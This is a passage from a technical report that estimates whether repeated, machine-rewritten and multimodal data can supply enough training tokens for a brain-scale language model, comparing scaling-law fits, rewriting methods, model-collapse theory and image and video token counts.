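N is in billions of parameters. The formula has a floor of 3.43, which an infinitely large model would reach on this text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of that floor. Strong weight decay makes a very large model safe to train on little text, but past a few parameters per token, making the model larger helps little.

Kim and colleagues got below that floor by ensembling, which means training several models and averaging their predictions. The models differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. One explanation is that several features may each be enough to make a prediction, but a single network tends to learn only one of them, and separately trained networks learn different ones. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models got below the floor for a single model of any size.

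| Recipe | Best loss on 200 million tokens | Text saved compared with the usual recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 3.75 | none |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | not given |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last column shows how many times as much text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss. The values below the first row are extrapolations to models or ensembles that nobody can train. For the models Kim and colleagues actually trained, the multiple was 2.09 for the best single model and 3.75 for an ensemble of five.

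Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, since every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids this by training one model to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, mixed it with the original text and trained a new model of 300 million parameters on the mixture. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the new model 3.36 and the best ordinary model of that size 3.57, so the new model kept 83 percent of the gain and needed an eighth of the compute to run. More surprisingly, when they used a single model of 300 million parameters as the teacher, the new model of the same size was better than its teacher and about matched the floor of 3.43.

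Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The loss fell at nearly the same rate for every recipe, so they expect the savings to persist with more text. But each curve is based on four points, and for the better recipes those points are extrapolations.

As a practical test, they also continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained with standard settings on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in text, but not all of it comes from repetition or ensembling. Training with standard settings on 4 billion tokens gave 30.6 percent, and smaller batches accounted for nearly four of the ten points the ensemble gained over that score.

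The usual recipe in these comparisons already repeats the text, so the savings are in addition to the gains from ordinary repetition. With the full factor of 5.17, 10^14 tokens would be worth 5.2 × 10^14. Four passes then bring this to 1.9 × 10^15, a tenth of what the brain-scale model needs. Using the sixteenfold ceiling instead gives 8.5 × 10^15, still short by a factor of 2.4. That estimate is too high, because the ceiling was fitted without most of the overfitted runs, while the saving was measured against a recipe that did overfit.

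### Formulas with a penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues build overfitting into the loss formula. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes and found that the damage grew with each pass, and was worse for larger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest version counts every repeated token as fresh text but adds a penalty:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(total tokens)^β + P × R × N/U

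With ordinary weight decay, P is 0.023. For the brain-scale model N/U is 10, so one extra pass adds 0.23 to the loss. In the same fit, the whole data penalty after one pass over 10^14 tokens is only about 0.005, so a second pass would add far more loss than it could remove. Raising the weight decay to 1.0 cuts P by about 70 percent, to 0.007, but an extra pass would still add 0.07. A developer following this formula would train the brain-scale model on the text only once.

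On a small scale the advice works well. Lovelace and colleagues took 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and trained the model that each formula recommended:

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

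But the best model here had about four parameters per token, in a run far smaller than any commercial one, and the formula behind the recommendation doesn't survive much extrapolation. It is a more flexible version of the penalty, with separate exponents for passes, model size and text:

penalty = P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

This version explains 99.5 percent of the variation among the repeated runs, against 95 percent for the simple version. At brain scale, one extra pass adds 53 to the loss with the constants for ordinary weight decay, and 0.016 with those for strong weight decay. An increase of 53 is impossible for any sensible model, since guessing at random among the tokenizer's 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4. The two predictions differ by a factor of more than 3,000 because of one training setting, so neither is usable.

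*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) supports the form of the equation, since the formula with the flexible penalty generally fits best of those it compares. But it argues that Lovelace and colleagues reached suboptimal recommendations because they used the same training settings at every scale.

A different formula rules out impossible losses from the start. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, writes:

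L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. T is the total number of training examples, counting repeats, and D is the number of distinct ones. The three parts of h account for too little training, overfitting, and a model that is too small. When h is small, the formula behaves much like Chinchilla's with an extra term. As h grows, the loss levels off at L₀ instead of rising without limit.

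In this formula, the overfitting term depends on the size of the model and the amount of distinct text, but not on the number of passes. If a developer keeps enlarging the model on 10^14 tokens, overfitting eventually outweighs the benefit, while further passes do no harm. Bryant therefore recommends less text and more passes when text is expensive. Lovelace and colleagues recommend fewer passes and a larger model once computing is plentiful. Each formula fits its own experiments, but their predictions differ for a brain-scale model trained on too little text.

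### A ceiling that falls as the text grows

The 2023 formula puts the same sixteenfold ceiling on every dataset. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let the ceiling vary. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, then continued on repeated text. They kept the exponential form but found that M, the most that repetition can add, shrinks with scale:

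M = K × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

D is the amount of fresh text, and the natural logarithm of K is 10.93. With N at 10^15 parameters and D at 10^14 tokens, D/N is 0.1 and M is 0.10. Unlimited repetition would therefore add only a tenth to the text, which would fall short by a factor of about 180 instead of 12.

The powers of N in this formula almost cancel, so for a given dataset M hardly depends on the model's size. M is about 22 for 200 million tokens, 1.7 for 100 billion and 0.1 for 10^14. A possible reason is that a large collection of text already repeats most of its patterns many times, so another pass adds less than it would with a small collection. Qin and colleagues conclude that the familiar advice of four passes is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should make fewer passes.

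The 8.7-billion-parameter model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for four passes is a partial check on Qin's formula, since it is much larger than any model in Qin's experiments. The four passes were equivalent to 2.7 passes over fresh text by Qin's formula and 3.7 by the 2023 formula. With these values, the 2023 loss formula predicts a loss about 1.1 percent and 0.2 percent higher, respectively, than with fresh text. The measured difference was 0.5 percent, so repetition helped more than Qin's formula predicts and less than the 2023 formula does. For the brain-scale model, the exact value of M hardly matters if the decline is real, because even if M were ten times what Qin's formula gives, repetition would only be equivalent to doubling the text.

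Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, removed overfitting from the question by tuning it away. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. For each of the 20 combinations they searched for the best number of passes, learning rate and weight decay. Halving the text raised the loss of large models more than that of small ones, which the Chinchilla formula can't reproduce. They propose a formula called SoftQ:

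L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The shortages of parameters and text combine inside the bracket, and the larger one dominates. Extra text therefore doesn't help a small model, and extra parameters don't help a large model trained on little text. After fitting the formula to the three smaller amounts of text, Xu and colleagues predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with about 0.03 for the Chinchilla and 2023 formulas.

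When parameters vastly exceed the text, SoftQ reduces to a formula in which only the text matters:

L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

U is in billions of tokens. Doubling the text lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 8 percent, and a larger model makes no difference. SoftQ's floor can't be right. The corrected Chinchilla formula puts the floor at 1.82, and Kim's curves for increasing amounts of text level off between 1.89 and 1.96. By SoftQ, a large enough model would get below all of these values with just 24 billion tokens. SoftQ describes the experiments it was fitted to very well, but it is no guide to the loss at 10^14 tokens.

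### Models that fill in hidden words

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random in a passage, using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. The hidden tokens change on every pass, so the model has something different to predict each time it sees the same passage. In 2025 two groups, led by Ni and by Prabhudesai, reported that masked diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when text is limited and training repeats it many times.

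Xu and colleagues suspected that the ordinary models in these comparisons had simply used too little weight decay. They trained both kinds, with 257 million parameters each, on 100 million tokens:

| Model | Loss with usual weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Masked diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay removes the diffusion model's advantage, but this doesn't prove that the ordinary model is better. A diffusion model's loss can only be bounded from above, so its true value may be lower than 3.48. The two kinds of model were also about equal at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

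Masking still helps a little when added to ordinary training. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and scored them on predicting the next token in both. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. The gain was smaller for small models, which are less prone to memorising. Using SoftQ, they estimate that masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. Masking also requires more computation per step, but this matters less to a developer who has run out of text.

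Masking also raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, from 45 to 55 percent, but this is less impressive than it looks because guessing would score 50. A gain of 1.3 times in text would do little for a brain-scale model. With unlimited passes under the 2023 formula, it would reduce the shortfall from 12 times to about 9 times.

### The distance to 10^14 tokens

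All these experiments are tiny compared with the text on the web:

| Study | Largest model in the main experiments | Most text | Factor to 10^14 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 9 billion parameters | 900 billion tokens, repeats included | at least 110 |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 billion | 3,300 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1.1 billion | 6 billion | 17,000 |
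| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion | 62,500 |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million | 250,000 |

The models are even further from brain scale, as the largest is about 110,000 times smaller than one with 10^15 parameters. The brain-scale model would have about ten parameters per token, and the few runs with at least that many used very little text. Lovelace and colleagues reached that ratio when they tested their formula with 5 billion parameters on 500 million tokens, and Xu and colleagues exceeded it with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens.

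The small runs are a problem even for predictions about single-pass training. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the ordinary single-pass formula to their own runs and got a data exponent of 0.43 and a size exponent of 0.30. With exponents this far apart, their constants imply that a model with 10^15 parameters needs only 1.2 × 10^14 tokens, or about one token for every eight parameters. Qin's constants give 3.8 × 10^14. Taken at face value, either figure would nearly eliminate the shortage of text without any repetition.

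A fit that includes much larger models gives good reason not to accept this. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to the Muennighoff runs, the exponents were closer together, at 0.39 and 0.34. With those constants, a model with 10^15 parameters would need about 10^16 tokens, half what the Chinchilla rule gives and almost 90 times what the fit to the small runs gives.

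## What machine-generated text can add

Developers who run short of human text can use a language model to generate more text. The brain-scale model needs 2 × 10^16 tokens, and generating that many would take very little computation compared with training on them. Their usefulness as training data is much harder to estimate. Estimates of how much machine-generated text can extend a collection of human text range from less than twofold to more than fiftyfold, partly because researchers measure the benefit in different ways.

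### The cost of generating the text

Generating a token takes only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP for each active parameter of the generator, the model that writes the text. Training takes 6 FLOP for each parameter of the new model. For the same number of tokens, with N_g as the generator's active parameters:

generation cost ÷ training cost = 2N_g ÷ 6N = N_g/(3N)

A generator with 10^11 active parameters would use 4 × 10^27 FLOP to write 2 × 10^16 tokens. That is one 30,000th of the 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP needed to train the brain-scale model, but about eight times the largest published compute estimate for any training run so far.

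Rewriting existing text takes twice as much compute as generating new text, because the generator has to read the source as well as write the new version. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, therefore count 4 FLOP per generator parameter for each rewritten token. They assume that the new version is as long as the source and that arithmetic, not memory access, limits the chips' speed. Small generators seem to rewrite well enough, which greatly reduces the compute needed. A generator with 1 billion parameters could rewrite 2 × 10^16 tokens with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the compute used in the largest training run. If the brain-scale model rewrote its own training text, the rewriting would add two thirds to the training compute.

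Companies already generate a great deal of text for their users. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 125 billion tokens. At that rate, generating 2 × 10^16 tokens would take about 440 years. In October 2025 Google said that it processed more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's because it includes everything users and programs feed into the models. Google would process 2 × 10^16 tokens in about 15 months, but if only one in ten was output, generating that many would take about 13 years.

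Text that developers generate for training is much scarcer. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, and calls this one of the largest publicly documented efforts of its kind. The brain-scale model would need 2,500 times as many tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the generated tokens are rewritten web text and 800 billion are code. Arcee evaluates its data as a whole, so we can't tell from its results how much the generated text contributed.

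### Rewriting existing text

To rewrite a collection, a developer gives the generator one document at a time with an instruction such as "turn this into a list of questions and answers". Each rewritten document should keep the facts of the original and change only how they are presented. The developer then mixes the rewritten documents with human-written text and trains a new model on the mixture.

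The instruction matters more than the generator. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens to compare instructions, generators and sources. For each combination they trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 tests:

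| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-rated pages from FineWeb, a web collection | 11.82 |
| DCLM, the best of the ordinary web collections | 13.77 |
| FineWeb pages, half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| FineWeb pages, half rewritten as questions and answers (FAQ) | 14.45 |
| FineWeb pages, half rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| FineWeb pages, half rewritten as mathematical problems | 15.31 |

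Rewriting text in a different format produces better training data than DCLM, but improving the prose alone does not. The tests include school mathematics and questions about tables, so part of the advantage may come from training text that resembles the tests. In the same experiments, a generator with 1 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 27 billion. When Niklaus and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 6.2 billion parameters, using a generator above 1 billion parameters still brought little further improvement.

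*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) measured loss instead, in over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth of the tokens to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and in a finer search the best share of rewritten text was about 30 percent. The generator had 7 billion parameters. In a comparison of generators, one with 8 billion parameters gave better results than one with 3 billion, contrary to the finding that 1 billion is enough, but one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion.

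The five- to tenfold reduction in training data that Kang and colleagues found cannot be counted in full against the factor of 67 that separates the brain-scale model from the stock of human text. They compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages, and rewriting partly works by cleaning up bad pages. The estimate of the effective stock already assumes that developers discard most of the web and keep the good part, so applying the full reduction would count some of the same improvement twice. Kang and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank somewhat in larger models.

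Roberts and colleagues fitted a scaling law that includes the share of rewritten text, R:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + repetition penalty

The first two terms are the usual penalties for limited model size and limited text. The floor E now depends on R, because a model trained on rewritten text learns slightly different language from what it has to predict. The last term applies only when the human text runs out and the developer repeats it.

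They first tested the law with plentiful web text and an outside generator, the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2. For general web text, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32 percent at 10^22 FLOP, where the fitted law levels off. For mathematics and code, the best share rose to 100 percent. A 22-billion-parameter model trained at the predicted best share came within 1.1 percent of the predicted loss. It scored 0.983 bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, compared with 1.061 for web text alone.

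The gain is very uneven. The 22-billion-parameter model's loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694 on computer code but did not fall on the web collection C4. SmolLM2 had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including far more code than the web text in the experiment contained. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from knowledge SmolLM2 had gained in that training. A developer who had already used all existing human text could not count on this benefit, because no generator would have been trained on more.

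### Rewriting when the human text is scarce

The better guide to brain scale is an experiment in which the developer has little human text and no generator already trained on a large amount of it. Roberts and colleagues ran one with 5 billion tokens of web text and models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a generator of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens, then trained it to follow instructions using 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. Models trained on the human text alone began to overfit after more than three passes. Mixtures of human and rewritten text reached a lower loss at every model size, and the best share of rewritten text rose with the amount of computation.

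Of the shares of rewritten text that Roberts and colleagues tried for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71 percent worked best at the largest budget, which was enough for 24 passes over the original text. By their cost formula, that run used about 12 tokens of rewritten text for every distinct human token, plus almost five passes over the human text. A brain-scale model trained on the 10^14 distinct tokens of usable web text would need about 200 tokens in total for each distinct one. Rewriting helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM, whose text is harder to improve on.

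*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human text machine-generated text can replace. The baseline was a model of 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens of web text, with the number of passes and the weight decay tuned to make it as good as possible. A generator with 8 billion parameters then rewrote every document up to 32 times. Training with these rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the same drop that 1.48 times as much human text would have given. By then, the generator had produced about 18 tokens for every human one, and more rewriting seemed unlikely to help further.

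Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the saving to 1.64 times. A different method, in which the generator cut each document into pieces and wrote a short explanation of how each piece follows from the text before it, raised it to 1.80 times. Both methods were still improving at 32 generated passages per document, and their gains added to those from ensembling. But Kim and colleagues relied on an outside generator, so even these modest savings may come partly from knowledge the generator already had.

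Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much larger savings. Their method, SynPro, updates the generator as the new model learns:

1. The generator rewrites each document in two ways. It rephrases the text, and it also turns the facts into another format, such as a question with its answer.
2. The new model trains on the originals and the rewritten versions until it stops improving on a separate set of text.
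3. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator. It gets a higher reward for text that is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the new model at its current stage.
4. The generator writes another set of versions, which join the training text, and training continues.

The method settled after three rounds. Yu and Xiong gave their models only 5 to 15 percent of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends, then estimated how much fresh text, read once, would have given the same average score on nine multiple-choice tests. Dividing by the amount of distinct text gives the worth of each human token:

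| Model | Distinct human tokens | Worth of each token with repetition | Worth of each token with SynPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.4 billion | 7 | 25 |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 8 | 43 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 7 | 56 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 7 | 26 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 5 | 18 |

SynPro's text is worth 3.4 to 8.6 times as much as plain repetition, depending on the row. Little of this advantage seems to come from an outside generator's knowledge. When Yu and Xiong built the generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, the advantage fell only from 5.2 to 4.8 times. Without reinforcement learning, it fell to 2.1 times. An untrained generator was often unfaithful to its source, and only 35 percent of its reformatted passages contained a relevant question and a correct answer, compared with 96 percent after training.

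The choice of tests favors SynPro, though, because rewritten questions and answers are good practice for multiple-choice questions. On CommonsenseQA, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 47 percent with SynPro and 42 percent with the same number of fresh tokens. HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, is closer to predicting ordinary text. There the model scored 54 percent with SynPro, 56 with fresh tokens and 52 with repetition, so SynPro closed less than half of the gap. SynPro also had a lower loss than repetition on unseen web text, which confirms that the gain is real, but Yu and Xiong don't convert that loss into an amount of fresh text.

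Each token is also worth less in larger experiments. In the three runs with a tenth of the recommended text, its worth fell from 43 to 26 to 18 as the amount of text grew fivefold. Three runs can't establish a trend, but the web has 10^14 distinct tokens, 25,000 times as many as the largest of these runs used.

Researchers disagree about whether rewriting will still help in large models. Qin and colleagues project that paraphrasing stops helping beyond 7 billion parameters, using a formula in which repetition helps less as models grow. Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this. But that model had plenty of fresh text and a generator with outside knowledge, so its results don't show whether rewriting would help a large model that had neither.

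### Generating new text from a prompt

A developer can also generate text that has no single source document. Kang and colleagues picked random keywords from web pages and had their generator write textbook chapters on those topics, with explanations, examples and exercises. Both the facts and the errors in such text come from what the generator retained from its training, and there is no original to check them against.

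Generated textbooks gave worse results than rewriting. Training on the textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web pages. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds never did. In the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained on Cosmopedia, an open collection of generated textbooks and similar material, scored 10.33, closer to the 8.83 for low-rated web pages than to the 13.77 for DCLM.

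Generated textbooks may be more useful for reasoning than for facts. Microsoft, which trained its Phi models on them, has argued that they particularly help with reasoning when web text offers diminishing returns, but has conceded that they leave gaps in models' factual knowledge. There also seems to be a limit to how much generated text on one subject is useful. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which a 123-billion-parameter model wrote mathematical text based on web documents. When models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters continued their training on this text, their improvement levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. Larger models reached this plateau with fewer tokens.

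### Solutions that a program can check

For some problems, a program can check whether an answer is right by running code against tests, comparing a number with the known answer or verifying every step of a formal proof. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and the program checks them. A developer can then keep the correct attempts as training text. With reinforcement learning, the developer instead adjusts the model's parameters after each batch so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely and attempts like the failures become less likely.

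A model can go beyond the examples people have given it by training on its own output when the results can be checked. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, started from the rules of chess and overtook the strongest chess programs by playing against itself, without any human games. In January 2025 DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, using problems with checkable answers and no worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to over 70 percent.

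The number of tokens involved is small by the standards of pretraining. For its finished model, R1, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 worked solutions in reasoning subjects. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total 6 billion tokens, one three-millionth of what the brain-scale model needs. Developers could generate many more attempts, but they also need new problems, and programs can't check most of what people write about.

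The result of a long attempt also teaches the model little. A pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit of information, however many tokens the attempt contains, and it gives the full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. By contrast, each token of ordinary text gives the model a separate prediction to learn from.

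Bio Anchors would count the whole attempt as a single data point with a long horizon, so a brain-scale model trained mainly by reinforcement learning could need far more than 2 × 10^16 tokens. Developers today use reinforcement learning after pretraining, when the model can already succeed some of the time. There is no accepted way to convert checked attempts into an equivalent amount of human text, so they can't be counted in the same total as rewritten text.

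### Model collapse

Models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues described this in 2024 and called it model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two stages they distinguish. The models first lose rare content, and later their output narrows and no longer resembles the original data.

Sampling alone can cause the early stage. Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens, and a model that has learned this exact frequency generates a million tokens. There is a 37 percent chance that the word doesn't appear. If it doesn't, the next model, trained only on those tokens, has no examples of the word to learn from, and no later generation can recover it.

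The spread of the data shrinks for a similar reason. If each generation draws M random values from the previous generation's bell curve and fits a new curve to them by the standard method of maximum likelihood, the new curve's variance is on average (1 − 1/M) times the previous one's. After n generations, the average variance is (1 − 1/M)^n times the original. With 100 values per generation, it falls to 37 percent of the original after 100 generations and below 1 percent after 500.

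Both examples throw away the original data after the first generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers would normally keep it and add the generated text. In their simplest case, they fit a linear model to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the newest set is a smaller and smaller part of the total, and the error after n generations is at most this multiple of the error from real data alone:

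1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

The sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. Accumulation therefore prevents collapse in this case, even though the share of real data falls towards zero. *Position* (2025), a paper on the different meanings of model collapse, stresses this point against claims that real data must keep a fixed share. The result is less encouraging for a developer who is short of text, because accumulation limits the error to 1.64 times the original but doesn't reduce it below the original.

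Later theory supports both sides. Dohmatob and colleagues proved a "strong" form of collapse for simplified models, in which a small fraction of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model. *Context Collapse* reports that as little as 0.1 percent can be enough. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation can avoid collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others collapse severely even when the real data stay in the training set. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that continuing to collect human data prevents collapse if the new data get enough weight, and that performance declines once synthetic data pass a critical amount.

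Actual language models have fared better than the strong form of the theory suggests. Kang and colleagues found no degradation from one round of training on rewritten text, although their textbook mixtures did show the predicted pattern. They didn't test successive generations. Yu and Xiong came a little closer to that with three rounds, and their results also support accumulating rewritten text across rounds. When they kept only the newest rewritten text in each round, SynPro's advantage over repetition fell from 5.2 times to 2.8 times.

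None of these experiments tested a mixture close to the one a brain-scale model would need. If 10^14 distinct human tokens were each used once and the rest of the training data were generated, human text would make up half a percent of the total. A developer could raise that share by repeating the human text, but only until repetition stops being useful.

### What generated text can and cannot contain

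Information theory puts a limit on rewriting. Let W stand for the facts about the world, X for the human text and Z for text from a generator that has learned only from X. Because Z depends on the world only through X, the data processing inequality applies:

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X)

I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. The generator can't supply a date or an experimental result that is neither on the web nor inferable from it, however many times it rewrites the web. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly explains collapse as a progressive loss of information about the real data.

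The inequality does not account for how easy the information is to learn. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them may take an enormous amount of computation, and writing them down saves the reader that work. Rewriting a document saves a model similar work on a smaller scale. One of Yu and Xiong's source documents mentions in passing that the Delphi method, a way of surveying experts, began in the American military. Turning that into a question and answer makes the fact harder to miss and also trains the model to retrieve it.

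The order of the text can matter for the same reason. When Kim and colleagues joined the versions of a document together, putting the original last worked best. They suspect that predicting a detailed original from looser versions is harder than the reverse, so it teaches the model more. This would also explain why generated text helps small models so much, since they extract only part of the information in each document and leave more for rewriting to bring out. A brain-scale model might extract more the first time, in which case rewriting would add less.

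A checker can add information because its results don't come from the corpus. In mathematics and code, the answer follows from the rules, so a model with unlimited computing power could work it out, but it is new to a real model. A robot or a laboratory experiment can return facts that nobody has written down in any form, but only as fast as somebody can run the tests.

### How far human text has stretched

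The brain-scale model needs 200 times as many tokens as the distinct usable web text contains. The factor of 67 describes the same gap, but it is measured against the effective stock, which already includes some repetition. The table applies the measured savings to the distinct text. The rows based on loss also include four passes over the text, equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. One of those rows adds the 5.17-fold saving that Kim and colleagues extrapolated for unlimited ensembles in their earlier study.

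| Evidence | Worth of each distinct token | Multiple of the effective stock | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with explanations, judged by loss | 7 | 2 | 30 times |
| The same, with unlimited ensembles | 34 | 11 | 6 times |
| SynPro, lowest result, judged by tests | 18 | 6 | 11 times |
| SynPro, highest result, judged by tests | 56 | 19 | 4 times |

Even the most favourable result, from a model with 400 million parameters, leaves the brain-scale model short of data by a factor of about four. The figure with ensembles is the least certain, because it comes from multiplying savings from separate experiments, and one of those savings is an extrapolation.

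For a model with 10^14 parameters, the distinct text available is 5 percent of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. That equals the lowest share in Yu and Xiong's runs, where SynPro made each token worth 25 tokens. If that held for 250,000 times as much text, rewriting would supply the 20-fold increase needed. At 10^15 parameters, the share is 0.5 percent, a tenth of the lowest in their runs.

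## What images, video and sound can add

Images and video record things that nobody has written down, so they can give a model facts that rewriting existing text could not supply. The images and video on the web amount to about 4 × 10^14 tokens by one estimate and 1.7 × 10^15 by another, which is 2 or 8 percent of the 2 × 10^16 that a brain-scale model needs. Both estimates depend on the number of tokens per image, which varies by a factor of nearly 50 between tokenizers. It is also unclear how much learning from images helps a model with text. In most experiments so far it has helped very little, apart from some gains in spatial reasoning.

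### How a picture becomes tokens

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, so software has to turn a picture into a sequence. The simplest way is to cut the picture into small squares, called patches, and convert each into a list of numbers that takes the place of a token. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and allows up to 1,536 per image.

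Other systems have a fixed dictionary of visual tokens. A separate network learns to convert a picture into a list of these tokens, from which it can approximately redraw the picture, and its designers decide how long the list is. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives several examples. The model Chameleon-34B uses 1,024 tokens for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and OpenAI charged for 255 tokens for the same size with GPT-4o. One research tokenizer needs only 32 for an image of 256 by 256.

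The size of the dictionary matters too. The research tokenizer has 2^11 entries, so each token carries at most 11 bits, while a typical text dictionary has 2^16 entries, or 16 bits per token. Epoch AI converts one into the other:

32 × 11/16 = 22 text-equivalent tokens per image

For video, the usual shortcut is to treat each second as one image. An hour then has 3,600 images, and the two rates give:

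3,600 × 22 ≈ 79,000 tokens

3,600 × 1,024 ≈ 3.7 million tokens

The transcript of an hour of continuous speech, at about three tokens a second, has 11,000 tokens. The same hour of video therefore has either 7 or 340 times as many tokens as the transcript. Sound has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses an audio tokenizer that produces 40 tokens a second, or 144,000 for the hour, and most of them record how the speaker sounds.

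### Two estimates of the stock

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people take a couple of trillion photographs a year. They count each photograph as about 30 tokens, the geometric mean of a low and a high value. An earlier study found that an image holds at least as much information as three tokens of text, while image encoders often use hundreds of tokens. Ten years of photographs then come to a few hundred trillion tokens. Their published figure of 300 trillion fits one trillion photographs a year rather than a couple of trillion.

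For video, they start from the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, which is nearly a trillion seconds a year. They assume ten years at that rate and divide by YouTube's 7 percent share of internet traffic to cover the rest of the web:

(9.5 × 10^11 seconds × 10 years) ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.35 × 10^14 seconds

Epoch AI's published estimate of the stock of video is 1,350 trillion tokens, which implies 10 tokens per second of video. The accompanying text gives a rate of 30, which would make the stock 4,050 trillion. The lower rate is easier to defend. Each frame of a video is so similar to the next that, by Epoch AI's figures, a second of compressed video takes up about a tenth as much storage as a high-resolution photograph.

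Epoch AI's later report has the same number of images but far less video:

| | Villalobos and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Tokens per image | 30 | 22 |
| Seconds of video | 135 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Tokens per second | 10 | 22 |
| Total tokens | 1,650 trillion | 440 trillion |

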